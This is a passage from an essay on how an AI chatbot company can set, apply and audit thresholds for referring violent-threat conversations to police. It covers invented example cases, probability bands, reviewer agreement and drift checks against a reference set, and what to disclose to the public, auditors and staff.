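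Investigators need an "unknown" option because the company sees so little of a user's life. In one study that Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues reviewed, researchers who relied on public information could not rate, on average, half of the items on an 18-item list. If investigators had to choose between "present" and "absent", some would treat a missing fact as reassuring and others as suspicious. *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* argues for recording such gaps in assessments of young people.

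The override lets the company handle cases the list didn't anticipate, but it can let bias back in. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* warns that assessors who depart from a tool's score may be responding to their moral judgment of the person rather than to the risk. Requiring a specific fact for each override makes this easier to spot. The company should also count its overrides, because a manager who changes one result in three has in effect replaced the written threshold.

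### A novelist, a teenager and a joke

These three cases and the investigators' estimates are invented. A novelist asks a chatbot to improve a scene in which a gunman attacks an imaginary shopping centre. A teenager uploads a photo of himself holding a gun and a map of his school, and asks which entrance is least busy, but gives no date. A third user writes, "I'm going to murder my brother on Saturday if he brings that potato salad again."

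| Case | Under the old wording | Indicators marked "present" | Two estimates | Under the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Probably no referral | None | 0.1% and 0.2% | Closed |
| Teenager | Depends on the reviewer | Real target, weapon, study of the place | 4% and 12% | Doubtful; referred if the psychologist is unsure |
| Joke | Probably no referral | Real target, date, stated intention | Both below 0.1% | Closed |

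The new wording makes the most difference in the teenager's case. Under the old wording, one reviewer might close the case because nothing suggests an attack is "imminent", while another might refer it because the gun and map make the danger "credible". Under the new wording, the missing date doesn't decide the case, and because the two investigators disagree, it goes to someone with more training. Both investigators could still underestimate the danger and close the case, but the file would then show that they had seen the gun and the map and still put the chance below 1%, so an auditor could challenge that estimate.

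The company shouldn't simply count indicators, because the joke has three, as many as the teenager's case, and nobody would take the joke seriously. A formula could give the weapon more points than the date, but the company would have no data for choosing the points.

The novelist's case is harder if she asks when the guards change shifts at a real shopping centre near her home. Under the illustrative policy, a fact counts if it is true outside the chat, even when the user presents it as fiction. Investigators would mark both a real target and study of the place as "present", and the case might become doubtful, though she may only want an accurate setting. Barez says current technology can't reliably tell a writer working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one, and human readers will sometimes fail too. The rule at least prevents a real planner from escaping scrutiny by adding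 "in my story". American prosecutors want a similar safeguard in chatbots, a crisis mode that users can't switch off by claiming to be role-playing, according to HeadTopics' *Prosecutors urge AI companies to add safeguards against gun violence*.

### Does an estimate of 4% mean anything?

An investigator who writes "4%" hasn't measured anything, so critics could fairly call the figure falsely precise. Even good assessment tools provide rather weak evidence. Suppose a tool gives a high rating to 65% of people who later commit violence and 35% of those who don't, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.69 implies. Ogonah and colleagues cite a violent reconviction rate of about 12% within two years of leaving a secure hospital. A high rating would raise the estimate for one of these patients to about 20%. But if only 1% of the users whose cases reach an investigator would attack someone, the same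 rating would raise the estimate for one of those users to just under 2%.

A checklist of that quality could therefore hardly ever justify a 10% estimate by itself. A gun photo and a school map in a chatbot conversation may be much stronger evidence than a patient's history, but nobody has measured how much stronger.

This is a good reason to use wide bands and ignore the difference between 4% and 5%. It also supports the rule that doubtful cases should be decided by whether there is a target and a weapon, which another person can look for in the transcript. It isn't a good reason to return to "credible", which would only hide the investigators' estimates.

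The company should not, however, present the figure to the police as a scientific finding. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* similarly argues that the categories used by structured clinical tools, such as "high risk", should not be read as probabilities. A referral would be more useful if it included the relevant messages, the chatbot's replies and the list of indicators, including the unknown ones that police records might settle.

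### Marking old cases again

The way investigators apply the new wording could also drift. They might gradually count vaguer statements as a "stated intention", or become more willing to write 10% after news of an attack. A company can use four checks to catch this.

The most important tool is a reference set. Suppose someone removes names and other identifying details from 200 old cases, most of them borderline, and a panel of experts then agrees on a verdict for each. Every three months, the company mixes these cases into the investigators' ordinary work, at about three a day. The investigators mark them without knowing which cases are old or what the panel decided. Some will recognise a memorable case, so the company should change minor details and hold a few cases back for later rounds. Any AI judge should mark the same set as part of the company's tests before each model update.

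The company should also set a target for agreement with the panel before it sees the results. It might require at least 85% agreement and a kappa of at least 0.60. The percentage is easier to explain, but easy cases can inflate it more than they inflate kappa.

Next, it can set a band for the flag rate. In the first section's example, the company flagged 1% of conversations in May and 1.3% in June. A band of 0.9% to 1.1% would have triggered a review in June. The staff should look for the cause before changing the cut-off, since a real rise in threats would also take the rate outside the band. Referrals need a much wider band because there are few of them. A team that averages 20 a month could easily make 12 in one month and 28 in another by chance.

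Finally, the company should keep a dated log of changes that records who made each one and why. Besides changes to the policy's wording, the log should include new classifiers, training sessions and staff changes, because these can alter decisions too.

### From 90% agreement to 75%

Suppose the investigators match the panel on 90% of the reference set in January and 75% in July, although the wording of the policy hasn't changed.

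| Panel's verdict | Cases | Referred in January | Referred in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| Do not refer | 120 | 10 | 42 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 114 |

Kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.51, so the team misses both targets. A drop this large on 200 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 cases, the same percentages would mean 18 matches in January and 15 in July, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

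The table also shows that the change was toward more referrals. The investigators now refer 42 cases that the panel would not, up from 10, while they miss about as many as before. The number of live referrals might not have revealed this, since a fall in the number of dangerous users could have offset the increase.

The staff then compare the marks for each indicator. In 30 of the 42 cases, investigators marked "a real target" as present because the user had named a city or a large group of people. The panel had counted only a person or place that police could find. The log contains no decision to widen the term, so the change is drift. Staff should also check whether long-serving investigators changed their reading of the term or new colleagues brought a different one, because the second problem calls for better training of recruits.

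The company now has to either restore the old meaning by adding the panel's definition to the policy or decide that threats against a whole city should count. If it broadens the meaning, it should log the change and have the panel mark the affected cases again. Either way, it should recheck the live cases since January whose outcome depended on this indicator. Investigators can tell the police if a report was based on a mistake, although they can't undo a police visit.

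Clearer instructions can increase agreement between raters. In Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review, the raters disagreed badly about bias in some parts of the older studies, so the team clarified the instructions and rated those parts again. Agreement rose from 0.23–0.43 to 0.90–0.95, where 1 is perfect. But they were rating research papers rather than dangerous people, and they rated the same papers twice. A company should test its clearer definition on cases the investigators haven't discussed, because agreement on cases they have discussed may only show that they remember the right answers.

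### What to publish and what to keep back

An outsider can't check a threshold without seeing some of its specification, but publishing all of it would help people avoid detection. The company can address this by giving different readers different levels of detail.

| Reader | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The time horizon, severity floor, kinds of indicator, probability bands and decision-makers; the number of cases at each stage; agreement on the reference set; dated changes to the standard |
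| A regulator or independent auditor | The reference set, the investigators' marks, the full rule for doubtful cases and the reasons for overrides |
| Staff who run the detection system | The classifiers' cut-offs and the exact signals that trigger them |

Users could then learn roughly when the company would report them, and the auditor could test whether the company did what it promised. The auditor should choose which files to read, since the company could leave out embarrassing ones. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI plans to include anonymised examples in its first safety report. These would be most informative if they included cases that reviewers considered but decided not to refer.

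Outside pressure for disclosure is growing. In December 2026, a group of American prosecutors wrote to several AI companies about gun violence (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). They asked, among other things, for each company's firearm safety policies to be published in one place and audited for as long as the service runs.

A careful planner could still use the public list to decide what to leave out, but someone that careful could also avoid discussing the attack with a chatbot, whatever the company published. The rule for doubtful cases would help such a person more, because it states which two facts can change the decision, so in the table only the auditor sees it. As a result, a teenager with a gun photo and a school map could not learn from the public policy exactly why the police came.
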